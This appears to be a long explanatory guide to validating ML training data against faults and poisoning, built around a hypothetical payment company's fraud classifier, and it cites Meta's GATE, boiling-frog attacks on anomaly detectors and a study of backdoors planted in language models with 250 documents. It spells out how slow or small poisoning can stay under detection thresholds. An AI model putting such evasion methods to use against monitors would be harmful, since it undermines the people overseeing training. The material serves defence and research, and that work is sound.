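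Their tests even raised an alarm on the original digit collection, whose split into training and test images researchers had long treated as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was real but did not affect the classifier's accuracy, so a correct alarm does not prove that the data is harmful.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found no single best measure. In its simulations, versions of MMD and KS were suitable for changes in the average, while other distances did better when the spread of values or the relationships between features changed. A company that does not know what kind of change to expect should therefore combine several tests.

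The most recent large comparison comes from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first repeated part of the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues and obtained similar results. They then took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system, left its features unchanged, added an artificial label and changed that label in some of the later rows. A faster approximation of MMD let them compare about 2.75 million rows at a time with 100,000 reference rows.

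In the scenarios with strong changes, where up to about a quarter of the labels in an affected section were different, this method raised an alarm in 80% of the affected sections and 3% of the others. In the weak scenarios, the researchers changed 0.29% to 0.57% of all labels, or about 1.4% in the most affected sections, and the method detected none of these changes. A simpler check, comparing the share of positive labels directly, might have revealed the change in the most affected sections if that share is normally steady. By the paper's figures, the share would have moved by about 0.6 percentage points in those sections, more than four times the random error with 100,000 reference rows.

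The KS test with the Bonferroni correction raised an alarm in every section, including the unchanged ones. The table contained identification numbers for products and their owners, and the researchers had compared the first rows of each section with the first rows of a fixed reference table instead of drawing random samples. The KS distance between the identification numbers in the sections and those in the reference rows was about 0.20, whether or not the labels had changed, while the changed label produced a distance of only 0.06. Pullu and colleagues have not yet established whether the identification numbers or the sampling caused the failure. The payment company can avoid both possible causes by leaving out such columns and sampling at random.

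These results come from a company preprint with a single run per scenario, and the detection rates may not carry over to other data.

### Thresholds from past batches

The formulas for KS and PSI assume that every record is an independent draw from an unchanging source, but real purchases are not independent. When a large shop holds a sale, thousands of similar payments arrive in the same week, and the distance from the reference data can exceed 0.019 even though nothing is wrong. Pullu and colleagues saw a similar effect in one section of their data, where all the tests gave unusually high values before they had changed anything. They attribute this to customers' behaviour at different times of day.

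The payment company should therefore run its tests on past batches before using the tests to judge new ones. It compares each of the last 52 batches with the reference data that would have been available at the time. If it can accept two false alarms a year, it sets the threshold just below the second-highest result. Before setting the threshold, staff need to inspect the batches with the highest results, because an error or attack among them would raise the threshold and help a similar one to pass.

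A year of weekly batches gives only a rough estimate. Pullu and colleagues based their MMD threshold on 29 unchanged sections, and one unusual section largely determined the result. The company can repeat the calculation as its history grows, but it should fix each threshold before the batch arrives and store it with the schema under the two-person rule. Otherwise, an insider could get any batch approved by raising the threshold after seeing the results.

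## Deciding when a failed check stops training

When a hash does not match or a batch exceeds its threshold, the payment company has to decide what to stop and for how long. A halt automatically keeps a training run from starting or continuing, or keeps its model out of use, until someone clears it. Meanwhile the company relies on an older model, so an unnecessary halt has a downside too.

### Four places to halt

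Rejecting the batch is the earliest way for the company to halt training. The 10,000 new records then stay in quarantine, and last week's model stays in use. The batch would have made up only 1% of the training set, so leaving it out does little harm unless it contained a new kind of fraud.

The company can also block the run. It needs to do this if the fault is in the approved data, the code or the configuration, because leaving out the new batch would not remove the fault.

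Pausing a run in progress makes sense only if the run is expensive to repeat. If the classifier trains in an hour, the company can cancel the run and start again later.

Finally, the company can let the run finish but withhold the model. Meta does this, according to *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). A retrained model goes live only if it is accurate enough on examples held back from training and the data passes a separate check. The accuracy test alone is not enough because the held-back examples come from the same days as the training data. If a logging fault has filled a feature with -1 in both, the model can pass the test and then do badly in live use.

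*Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends automating everything from data collection to deployment because manual steps are error-prone. It makes an exception for business-critical models, which people may want to inspect before deployment. This exception probably covers fraud classifiers.

### Automatic stops and reviews

The payment company could use these rules:

| Failure | Automatic response | What clears it |
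|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature mismatch | Block the run | Restoring the approved files, or approving a new version |
| Broken schema rule, such as 9,000 records instead of 10,000 | Keep the batch in quarantine | A corrected delivery |
| Large statistical difference | Keep the batch in quarantine | A review by two people |
| Small but significant statistical difference | Train, but withhold the model | A review by one person |
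| No result from a check | Block the run | A completed check |

A hash mismatch needs no judgement, but a statistical alarm can have a harmless cause, such as a holiday, so a person has to look at it before the company rejects the data.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a similar stepped response for models in live use. When a program detects drift, it raises an alert and temporarily monitors the model more strictly if it has too few labels to retrain safely or the current model still performs well enough. If enough labels arrive while the drift continues, it retrains. The payment company should be careful about retraining, because if criminals caused the drift by planting records, training on those records completes their attack.

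If the checking service crashes, the training job receives no result. It has to treat this as a failed check, or an attacker could get any batch through by crashing the service. In the simplest design, the service signs a pass for one dataset version, and the training job starts only if it finds a valid pass for the version it is about to load. The pass should state how many records the service tested, because checks run on an empty file may find nothing wrong. During a long outage, staff can run the checks on another machine or delay training, since a weekly run can usually wait a day.

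### Blocking too often and too rarely at Meta

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of such a system in a large company. It describes Meta, which retrains many of its models several times a week. The system has to stop broken models from going live without blocking new models so often that the live ones become stale.

A model retrained on faulty data can make worse predictions even after engineers have fixed the data. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound. The features that describe sound become wrong, and models retrained on them learn the wrong values. Once the sound works again, the data returns to normal and those models' predictions get worse a second time. At Meta, fixing such a bug often takes longer than the time between two training runs.

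Training can't stop for every fault either. Meta's datasets have tens of thousands of features, and some of them are almost always broken. If an unimportant feature fails, the model's accuracy usually stays the same.

Meta first tried a simple rule that alerted the engineer on duty if the share of non-missing values in any feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced it, a problem Singh calls alarm fatigue. Some engineers improved the results by adjusting the limit by hand, but they eventually abandoned the method because it took too much work. Since a silenced alert can't warn anyone of a real failure, the false alarm rate mattered as much to Meta as the detection rate.

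### How GATE compares days

Shankar and colleagues then built GATE, which works in four steps:

1. For each feature, a program calculates six statistics from the day's data: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the frequency of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
2. It converts each statistic into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between today's value and the average of the past seven days. If the share of values present averages 98% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a fall to 96% gives a z-score of −4.
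3. It sorts correlated features into groups, using about a month of earlier summaries, and averages the size of the z-scores in each group.
4. It compares the resulting list of numbers with the lists for earlier days, one day at a time. If the list is unusually far from even the most similar earlier days, it raises an alarm.

Grouping reduces false alarms because one event often affects many features. Meta's data might have separate features for whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. These features rise and fall together, so three separate tests would raise three alarms about one change. But averaging can hide a fault in a single feature. If one feature in a group of 30 has a z-score of 15 and the others have 1, the group's average is about 1.5.

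The comparison with individual days accounts for regular patterns. A Saturday may differ sharply from the Friday before it and from the past week's average, but it resembles earlier Saturdays.

### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that predict whether a user will click on recommended media. Each dataset covered about a month of daily data from the summer of 2022 and had at least 20,000 features. They counted a day as a failure if the model's error rose, its probabilities diverged from the actual clicks, or the number of clicks fell, each by more than a set limit. They repeated the test with three sets of limits, from mild to severe.

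Their main measure was precision at 90% recall. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the failures (recall), then compared the share of alarms that were justified (precision). The baseline was a 2021 method by Redyuk and colleagues, which also compares each day's statistics with those from earlier days but treats every feature separately.

GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's in the first pipeline and 1.3 times in the second, an average of 2.1 times. It scored a day's data in about 5 seconds, or 50 seconds including the grouping. A test based only on the Wasserstein distance matched GATE at some severity levels, but it was too slow for more than about 10,000 features.

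These ratios are based on few events. With the most severe limits, the first pipeline had failures on 17% of its days, or about five days, so a method had to catch all five to reach 90% recall. The second pipeline had failures on 44% to 59% of its days, so an alarm every day would have been justified about half the time, which left little room for improvement.

The study also did not test for tampering. It defined data as corrupted if it lowered the model's performance, so data that planted a backdoor without changing ordinary accuracy would count as good.

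### Newer validation methods

Shankar and colleagues have since released GATE as a free Python module, which now also handles embeddings. They report that in its first week GATE raised alarms almost at random, because it had too few earlier days for comparison. They suggest that new users rely on simpler rules during that period, such as the 30% limit on missing values.

In *Auto-Validate by-History*, Tu, He and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft instead let the user choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 0.01%. Their program then studies past batches to find the combination of checks that should catch the most faults within that limit. If the rate holds for each of the payment company's 20 features, the company can expect one false alarm in about ten years. With 20,000 features checked daily, the same rate would produce two false alarms a day.

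The researchers followed 2,000 columns of production data through 60 consecutive runs. After inspecting a sample of real batches and finding no faults, they counted any alarm on a real batch as false. To measure recall, they replaced batches with similar columns from elsewhere or inserted common errors. Their method outperformed more than 20 others, including Google's and Amazon's validation tools, which raised few false alarms but missed many errors. The researchers' method had the most trouble detecting occasional changes to single characters. The errors were not designed to escape detection, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

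Other researchers want to judge data by how it will be used. *PrismaDV* (2026) reads the code of each program that uses a dataset and generates checks for that program's needs. For example, missing postcodes might stop a delivery forecast but make no difference to a fraud classifier. To test such systems, the paper provides datasets with 25 deliberately damaged batches each, every one labelled safe or harmful for each program. A language model helped write the programs because companies rarely publish theirs. *"Will This Data Break My Task?"* (2026) lets users build similar checks interactively.

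### How many halts are justified

Even a good check raises mostly false alarms if bad batches are rare. Suppose one batch in 50 is corrupted, the check catches 90% of corrupted batches, and 5% of good batches raise an alarm. Out of 1,000 batches:

- 20 are corrupted, and the check catches 18.
- 980 are good, and 49 of them raise an alarm.

The check raises 67 alarms, of which 18 (27%) are justified. Tampering is probably much rarer than accidental corruption. If somebody tampers with one batch in 1,000, the same calculation gives 9 justified alarms and about 500 false ones in 10,000 batches, so under 2% of the alarms are due to tampering.

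| Share of bad batches | Justified alarms at a 5% false alarm rate | Justified alarms at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8% |

The table assumes that the check still catches 90% of bad batches at the lower false alarm rate. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the check miss more bad batches.

At a 27% chance of corruption, the company stops 49 good batches for every 18 corrupted ones. Automatic halts are therefore worthwhile if training on a corrupted batch costs more than 2.7 times as much as an unnecessary halt. If tampering were the only concern, training on a tampered batch would have to cost about 56 times as much as an unnecessary halt.

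The company can estimate the cost of a halt by testing the current model and a model one week older on last month's payments. The additional fraud that the older model misses is the cost of a one-week delay. The company should repeat this for longer delays, because the cost may rise quickly once criminals adopt a new method.

A review acts as a second check. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the corrupted batches and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones, whatever the first check found. Of the 67 batches, they would reject about 16 corrupted ones and two or three good ones, so 87% of the rejections would be correct, but they would let two corrupted batches through.

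At the rates above, the payment company's check would catch one tampered batch in about 21 years of weekly training. Reviewers will come to assume that every alarm is a software fault, so the procedure should require them to inspect the access log each time, even if another explanation seems obvious.

### What to do after a halt

The company keeps the current model in use, preserves the batch and the logs, and then takes these steps:

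1. Compare the versions with the reconciliation program. An unapproved change to old records needs a security investigation, whatever the statistics show.
2. Find the source and the features that moved. The program repeats the comparison for each merchant feed, contractor and version of the cleaning code. With 20 sources and 20 features there are 400 comparisons, and about 20 will exceed a 5% threshold by chance, so staff should start with the largest differences.
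3. Look for a software fault, including recent changes to code and suppliers' systems.
4. Look for a real-world change, and confirm it with evidence from outside the pipeline.
5. Reject, repair or approve the batch.

The second step often reveals the cause. Shankar and colleagues describe a model whose performance had fallen sharply and whose engineers had spent several days looking for the reason. The model had more than 10,000 features, most with at least one unusual statistic. GATE ranked the groups by how unusual they were, and many features in the top group had names related to audio, so the engineers could see that the fault involved sound.

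For the third step, Tu and colleagues list faults that companies have reported. Columns appear or vanish, and the number of rows suddenly changes. At Google, a network failure caused a sharp rise in missing values. In another case at Google, a program began recording the age of web pages in hours instead of days, so a 30-day-old page had an age of 720. At Amazon, a language code changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB", and programs treated the two as different values.

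Suppose that distances at the payment company rose by 61% in merchant feed A and stayed the same in the other feeds. The likely cause is a switch from miles to kilometres, which the merchant can confirm.

Real-world changes take two main forms. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) illustrates them with a model that predicts whether taxi passengers will leave a large tip. On New Year's Eve, more rides start near Times Square, but the same kind of ride still earns the same tip. In a recession, the rides may look the same while passengers tip less. The payment company can check for the first kind of change using sales calendars and merchants' own totals. The second kind changes the link between features and labels, so the company needs reliable labels to detect it, and those may take weeks to arrive.

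The company approves the batch if the change is real and harmless. It should not raise the threshold or replace the reference data at the same time, because those decisions affect every later batch. If the cause is a known fault, such as the switch to kilometres, an engineer converts the values and submits a new batch, which goes through all the checks again.

Automatic repair is riskier because it could replace planted values with plausible ones and remove the sign of an attack. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) presents a neural network that both detects and corrects faulty records. If the company uses such a program, it should keep the original records. NSA recommends programs that remove suspicious data points before training. For a fraud classifier, these programs may delete the examples that the model most needs, because fraud is rare and often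 looks unusual.

If nobody finds a cause, the batch stays in quarantine for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and then the company rejects it. The company should delete the data only once the investigation has ended.

### Overrides

An override lets training continue even though nobody has explained the alarm. The company might want one if a new kind of fraud is spreading and the held batch contains the first examples of it.

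Two people should sign each override, and neither should be responsible for meeting the release date. One might come from the security team and the other from the fraud team. An AI agent may prepare the evidence but should not sign. Nobody should be able to override a hash mismatch, because the company can restore the approved files or put a changed version through normal approval.

For each override, the audit log records the dataset version's hash, the failed check and its result, the reason for the override, the evidence and both signatures. An override applies only to that version, so the same checks run on next week's batch. A general setting that turns checks off would be dangerous, because people forget to turn them on again. When Meta's engineers silenced the alerts, they in effect overrode them permanently.

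When staff override most alarms, say nine of the last ten, there is a good chance they will also override one raised by an attacker's batch. The company should review each override about six weeks later, when the labels are more reliable, to find out whether the batch was harmless. If nearly all the batches were harmless, it should improve the check, or raise the threshold after testing the new value on past batches.

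An attacker may also cause halts deliberately. With the corrected KS threshold of 0.026, about 260 one-dollar purchases in a weekly batch could trigger an alarm if such small payments are normally rare. For less than 300 dollars a week, a criminal could keep the classifier from learning about a new fraud method. Repeated false alarms might also persuade staff to override the next one or raise the threshold, which would make a later attack easier.

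The company can limit the damage by holding back only the affected source. If the purchases all went through merchant feed A, it can make a smaller batch from the other feeds, with two people approving the batch as an exception to the 10,000-record rule. A senior manager should also review any series of halts that delays retraining by more than two weeks. The triage records will help show whether the same accounts or merchants keep causing the halts.

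### Weekly retraining and runs that last months

For the payment company, a halt delays one cheap run, and staff can often finish the investigation before the next run. But a developer may train a large language model for months. If that run uses 10,000 processors at 2 dollars an hour each, a pause that leaves them idle costs 480,000 dollars a day.

A 5% false alarm rate would be too high for such a run. If the developer divides the data into 1,000 parts and tests each one as training reaches it, about 50 harmless parts will trigger a pause. The developer should therefore complete the statistical tests and reviews before the run begins. During the run, the training program then only needs to recompute each part's hash before loading it. If a hash does not match, the program can pause while staff check how far the damage extends. Once they have ruled out a wider intrusion, the program can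 continue with other approved parts, but it must log the new order.

Problems are more expensive when developers find them after the model has learned from the data. Developers regularly save the state of a run as a checkpoint, from which they can restart. If they discover that a part of the data loaded ten days ago was poisoned, they can return to the last checkpoint from before it was loaded, but they lose 4.8 million dollars' worth of computing. This requires a checkpoint that old and a record of when the program loaded each part.

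Developers face more pressure to override a failed check when a training run is long, because they can see what each hour of investigation costs, while the harm from poisoned data is uncertain. They should decide before the run starts who may restart it after a halt, which failures require a return to a checkpoint, and how much money to set aside for pauses.

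## Gradual manipulation

The payment company's statistical checks compare each new batch with reference data. If the reference is always last week's batch, someone who alters the data slowly enough can continue for months without halting training.

### Moving and fixed reference data

Suppose a criminal's purchases shift the payment amounts by 0.005 in KS distance each week, always in the same direction. The company's threshold is 0.026. Two random samples of 10,000 payments differ by about 0.012 on average even if nothing has changed, so a comparison with last week's batch will almost never reveal the shift. After 20 weeks, the amounts have moved by 0.10.

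Now suppose the company compares every batch with the same 10,000 trusted payments, collected before the purchases began. The distance is 0.025 in week 5 and passes the threshold in week 6, when it reaches 0.030. These figures are approximate because of sampling noise, so the alarm could come a week or two earlier or later.

Many companies choose something in between and draw the reference data from several recent batches. If a company draws it evenly from the last ten weekly batches, the reference records are 5.5 weeks old on average, so under a steady trend the new batch differs from them by 5.5 times the weekly change. The table uses the same calculation for other choices and ignores sampling noise.

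| Reference data | Fastest weekly change that stays below the threshold | Time needed to move a feature by 0.10 unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous batch | 0.026 | 4 weeks |
| Last 10 batches | 0.0047 | 21 weeks |
| Last 52 batches | 0.0010 | 2 years |
| Fixed sample | No steady change stays below it for long | Not possible |

Comparing new data with a longer window of past data slows the attacker down, but only comparing it with a fixed sample limits the total change. Meta's GATE, which compares each day's data with the past seven days, is near the top of this table.

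### Network detectors that learn from their own traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured what an attacker can gain from a reference that is regularly updated. They studied a program that monitors a large computer network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The program uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. Four such patterns describe most normal traffic, and the program raises an alarm when a measurement fits them badly. It relearns the patterns each week from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

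The researchers used traffic records from Abilene, a 12-site network, with 2,016 measurements a week for each of 54 links. They added traffic along one route during the week before a simulated flood, so that the program would learn to treat large swings on that route as normal. Without the added traffic, the program missed 4% of floods. When the added traffic averaged 4% of the volume on the affected links, the program missed twice as many, and at 10% it missed 24%.

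The researchers then spread the manipulation over several weeks. When the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. They call this a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. Letting the program learn more than four patterns did not solve the problem.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a new version of the detector, called ANTIDOTE, as a defence. The original looks for the directions in which traffic has the greatest variance, a measure that a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 10, 12, 14, 16 and 1,000, the standard deviation is about 395, but the median absolute deviation is 2. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with a formula that allows for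 more frequent large deviations in normal traffic.

Moderate poisoning made the original detector perform almost like random guessing but had little effect on ANTIDOTE's model. Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all routes through the network. Its advantage over the original detector grew with the amount of poisoning, and the two had almost the same error rates on clean data.

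The payment company could easily use medians in its own checks. Medians would help against a few extreme payments, but less against a criminal whose purchases all look ordinary, because the median also moves if those purchases make up a growing share of the batch.

### Water plants and malware

Later research on industrial systems at first seemed more reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild normal sensor readings, so a large error suggests that somebody has falsified the data. The readings came from a small water treatment plant built for research, where earlier experimenters had staged attacks such as falsely reporting a low water level to make a tank overflow.

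Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings while the detector was retraining. They tried to hide ten of the recorded attacks and failed with all ten at full size, but could hide four after reducing the size of the false readings. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

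The researchers attribute this to the physical laws that connect the readings. If water flows into a tank, the water level has to rise, so a false level reading contradicts the flow meter. Payments have fewer such constraints. A person can spend any amount at any hour, so the result may not carry over to the payment company's data.

It did not fully hold up for water plants either. In a follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai simulated seven attacks by altering normal readings from the same plant. They could hide all seven when the detector examined very short stretches of data, and most of them when it examined longer stretches. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any false reading.

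However, the attacker often needed more poisoned data than there was original training data. Over such a long period, ordinary changes in the plant could undo the manipulation, or an operator might notice it. Kravchik and colleagues also tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** Most tests used 0.2, but the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's data. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poisoned data and made some attacks impossible.
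- **Longer stretches of data.** These also made poisoning harder, and reduced the detector's overall score by only 2% to 4%.
- **Two detectors.** One examined short stretches and the other long ones, and either could raise an alarm. On artificial signals, hiding one attack took 8 poisoned samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both.

Research on malware also suggests that combining different checks can help. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) paired a malware classifier with a second model that picks out unusual files for human inspection. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass the classifier and stay out of the 500 files the second model ranked as most unusual. The researchers planted a trigger in harmless, correctly labelled files and retrained both models on them.

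Planting more files sometimes made the attack less successful. The second model had to tell the many planted files apart, and it learned to place files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. Malware with the trigger then looked more unusual and was more likely to reach an inspector. Yang and colleagues planted the files in a single round, so their experiment did not test gradual manipulation.

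### Does a slow change mean drift?

The NSA suggests using the speed of a change in a model's performance to distinguish drift from an attack. A slow change is more likely to come from drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

Watching for sudden changes in training data is reasonable against an attacker in a hurry. A thief with an engineer's stolen password may lose access within days, so they have to change many labels at once. Most slow changes are harmless, since customers' habits and prices change all the time.

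But abrupt changes often have innocent causes, such as the switch from miles to kilometres. NSA also lists a company merger as a cause of drift, and a merger can change the data overnight too.

The advice is also unsafe against a patient adversary, who can choose how fast the data changes. Suppose the company investigates 50 slow trends over several years and one of them is an attack. If the staff always assume drift, they will be right 98% of the time but miss the only attack.

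The retraining procedure can rest on the same assumption. Kravchik and Shabtai's detector retrains only on data that raises no alarm, on the reasoning that real drift is gradual. This rule keeps out sudden changes but lets in slow poisoning, and each retraining makes the next small change look normal.

The company can still use the speed of a change to decide where to look first. After an abrupt change, staff check recent software updates and the access log. After a gradual one, they compare merchants and customer accounts, because a general rise in prices should appear across most of them, while a criminal can usually influence only some. They should not close an alarm just because the change was slow.

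### Honest drift and fixed references

A fixed reference sample becomes less useful as the world changes. Suppose payment amounts follow an exponential distribution and prices rise by 3% a year. After about two and a half years, the KS distance from the original sample passes 0.026 even without manipulation. From then on, the check raises an alarm most weeks and cannot distinguish higher prices from a criminal's additional purchases.

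The effect can be much larger in other systems. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on a water plant that changed so much between two sets of readings that a detector trained on the first set was useless on the second.

The company therefore has to renew its fixed sample periodically, which gives an attacker another opportunity. If staff replace the sample with the latest data every three months, an attacker who moves a feature by 0.025 each quarter can shift it by 0.10 in a year. Each renewal needs two people's approval and an explanation for every feature that has moved, supported by evidence from outside the pipeline, such as official price statistics. The company should also keep all earlier samples and compare each proposed sample with the oldest one to measure the total change.

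Seasonal changes cause a similar problem. If the trusted payments all come from April, every December will look suspicious. Using a sample spread over a full year reduces this problem, and comparing each December with a trusted earlier December reduces it further.

A larger fixed sample makes the check more sensitive because random variation affects it less. With 100,000 trusted payments instead of 10,000, the threshold falls from 0.026 to 0.019, and the trend of 0.005 a week crosses it in about week 4. However, the check will also detect legitimate drift sooner.

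### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations from an expected value, so that a lasting change eventually triggers an alarm even if no single week looks unusual. Suppose the average payment in a trusted year was 40 dollars, and the weekly averages had a standard deviation of 1 dollar. For each week t, the program calculates z_t, the number of standard deviations by which that week's average exceeds 40 dollars. It then updates a running total:

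S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

The 0.5 is the allowance, which the program subtracts every week so that random ups and downs do not accumulate. The total starts at 0 and never falls below it. If the total exceeds a limit of 5, the program raises an alarm.

In this invented example, the true average has risen permanently to 41 dollars:

| Week | Average payment (dollars) | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
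| 1 | 40.80 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 41.50 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40.20 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 41.90 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 41.10 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 40.40 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 41.60 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 41.30 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 40.50 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 41.20 | 1.2 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The average deviation is one standard deviation, so the total grows by about 0.5 a week and takes about 10 weeks to reach the limit. A simpler rule would raise an alarm only if a single week were three standard deviations from the expected value. After the rise to 41 dollars, a week would have to be another two standard deviations higher to trigger it. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is 2.3% each week, so the company would wait about 44 weeks on average for an alarm.

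The chart also causes fewer false alarms than the three-deviation rule. With two running totals, one for rises and one for falls, a single feature produces a false alarm about once in 465 weeks, compared with once in 370 under the rule. For 20 features, that is one false alarm about every 23 weeks. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 reduces this to one about every 64 weeks but delays detection of the rise to 41 dollars by about two weeks. These figures assume that the weeks are independent, so the company should test the chart on past batches, as it does its other checks.

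The expected value in a cumulative-sum chart has to stay fixed. If the program recalculates it from the last ten weeks, 41 dollars will soon count as normal and the total will stop growing. Renewing the expected value therefore takes the same care as renewing a fixed sample.

The company should chart measures that can go up or down, such as the average amount or the share of payments labelled fraudulent. KS distances are less suitable because they have no direction, so opposite changes in successive weeks would add up instead of cancelling out.

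An attacker can also exploit the allowance by keeping the change small. If the average rises by only 25 cents, the program usually subtracts more than it adds, and the alarm takes nearly three years on average to go off. If the company reduces the allowance, it will get more false alarms unless it raises the limit.

### Limits on each source

The company can also limit how much of a batch comes from any one merchant or cardholder. If a source supplies 1% of the records and the rest stay the same, it cannot move any feature by more than 0.01 in KS distance. To shift the payment amounts by 0.10, a criminal must supply at least 10% of the batch. In the example with a weekly change of 0.005, the criminal must plant at least 50 records in the first week, 1,000 in the twentieth, and 10,500 in total.

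A limit of this kind works even if the company's reference moves. Suppose the company rejects any payment more than 500 dollars above the average of the previous batch. The honest payments average 40 dollars, and a criminal who controls 1% of each batch always pays the highest amount allowed. In the first week, the criminal's payments raise the average by 1% of 500 dollars, or 5 dollars. The permitted maximum then rises by 5 dollars, but this adds only another 5 cents to the next average. If the criminal's share of the batch is p, the total rise can never exceed

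500 × p / (1 − p)

However long the criminal continues, the maximum is 5.05 dollars for a share of 1%, about 56 dollars for 10%, and 500 dollars for 50%. If the criminal supplies the whole batch, the average can rise by 500 dollars every week indefinitely. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* contains a fuller analysis of detectors that track the centre of their data, with bounds on the effect of poisoning under different limits on the attacker.

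The hard part is deciding what counts as one source. A criminal with 50 cards could stay below any per-card limit. The company should apply the limit to identities that are difficult to create, such as merchants with a signed contract, and treat cards that share an address or a device as one customer.

Limits also remove honest data. If a supermarket chain accounts for 8% of all payments and the limit is 1%, the company has to leave out 700 of the chain's 800 weekly records. The classifier then sees too few supermarket purchases and may judge them less accurately. For a few large, well-known merchants, the company could keep all the records and compare each merchant with its own fixed reference.

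### Delayed use of new data

A fixed reference or a cumulative-sum chart detects a slow change only after several batches have arrived. If the company trains on each batch immediately, the classifier will have learned from the earlier ones by the time the alarm comes. With a fixed sample of 10,000 payments, the trend of 0.005 a week triggers an alarm in about week 6. If the company quarantines every batch for six weeks, it can still inspect or reject all the affected batches before training on them.

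The quarantine has to last at least as long as detection takes, so a chart that takes ten weeks to detect a change needs a quarantine of about ten weeks. It also has to be long enough to catch slower changes. At half the speed, the same trend would take about 11 weeks to cross the threshold, and a six-week quarantine would have let about five of the altered batches through.

The quarantine also delays the classifier's learning about new kinds of fraud, so the company could shorten it for established merchants and keep the full delay for new ones. However, a criminal can run an honest shop for a year to qualify for the shorter delay, so the company still needs to compare established merchants' data with a fixed reference.

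## Small changes and changes that look normal

An attacker who needs only a few records can put them all into one weekly batch and still stay below the threshold, so they have no reason to spread them over months.

### How many records fit below the threshold

Suppose an attacker replaces k of the n records in a batch. For any amount x, the number of payments of x dollars or less changes by at most k, so their share changes by at most k/n. If e is the replaced fraction k/n, then

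|F_altered(x) − F_original(x)| ≤ e for every x

The KS distance between the altered and the original batch is the largest of these gaps, so it cannot exceed e either. The same limit applies to each of the 20 features, even if the attacker changes all 20 in every replaced record.

At the payment company, 250 replaced records are 2.5% of a weekly batch and 0.025% of the full training set. They can change the batch's KS distance for any feature by at most 0.025, just under the threshold of 0.026. To cause the maximum change, the attacker would have to shift all 250 values in the same direction, and random variation in the unaltered records could then push the distance over the threshold. A careful attacker copies the amounts, hours and distances of ordinary payments and changes only what the attack needs, so the KS distance hardly changes.

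The detection limit of this check, the smallest change it can be expected to notice, is therefore about 260 records. Collecting more data does not reduce that number. If the batch and the reference data both have n records, the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the share that a fixed number of records represents shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The number of records that fit below the threshold grows with √n:

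| Records in the batch and in the reference data | KS threshold | Records that fit below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.026 | About 260 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0026 | About 2,600 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00026 | About 26,000 |

A more specific check can detect smaller changes. If 100 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent and an insider relabels 50 of them as legitimate, the features stay the same but the share labelled as fraud falls from 1% to 0.5%. That share typically differs by about 0.14 percentage points between two unaltered batches, so a direct check on it would catch the change. It would miss ten relabelled payments, which lower the share by only 0.1 points.

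### 250 poisoned documents at every model size

Whether a few hundred records matter depends on how many an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, made in earlier studies of language models, that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, that percentage means an unrealistic amount of text.

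The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

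The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

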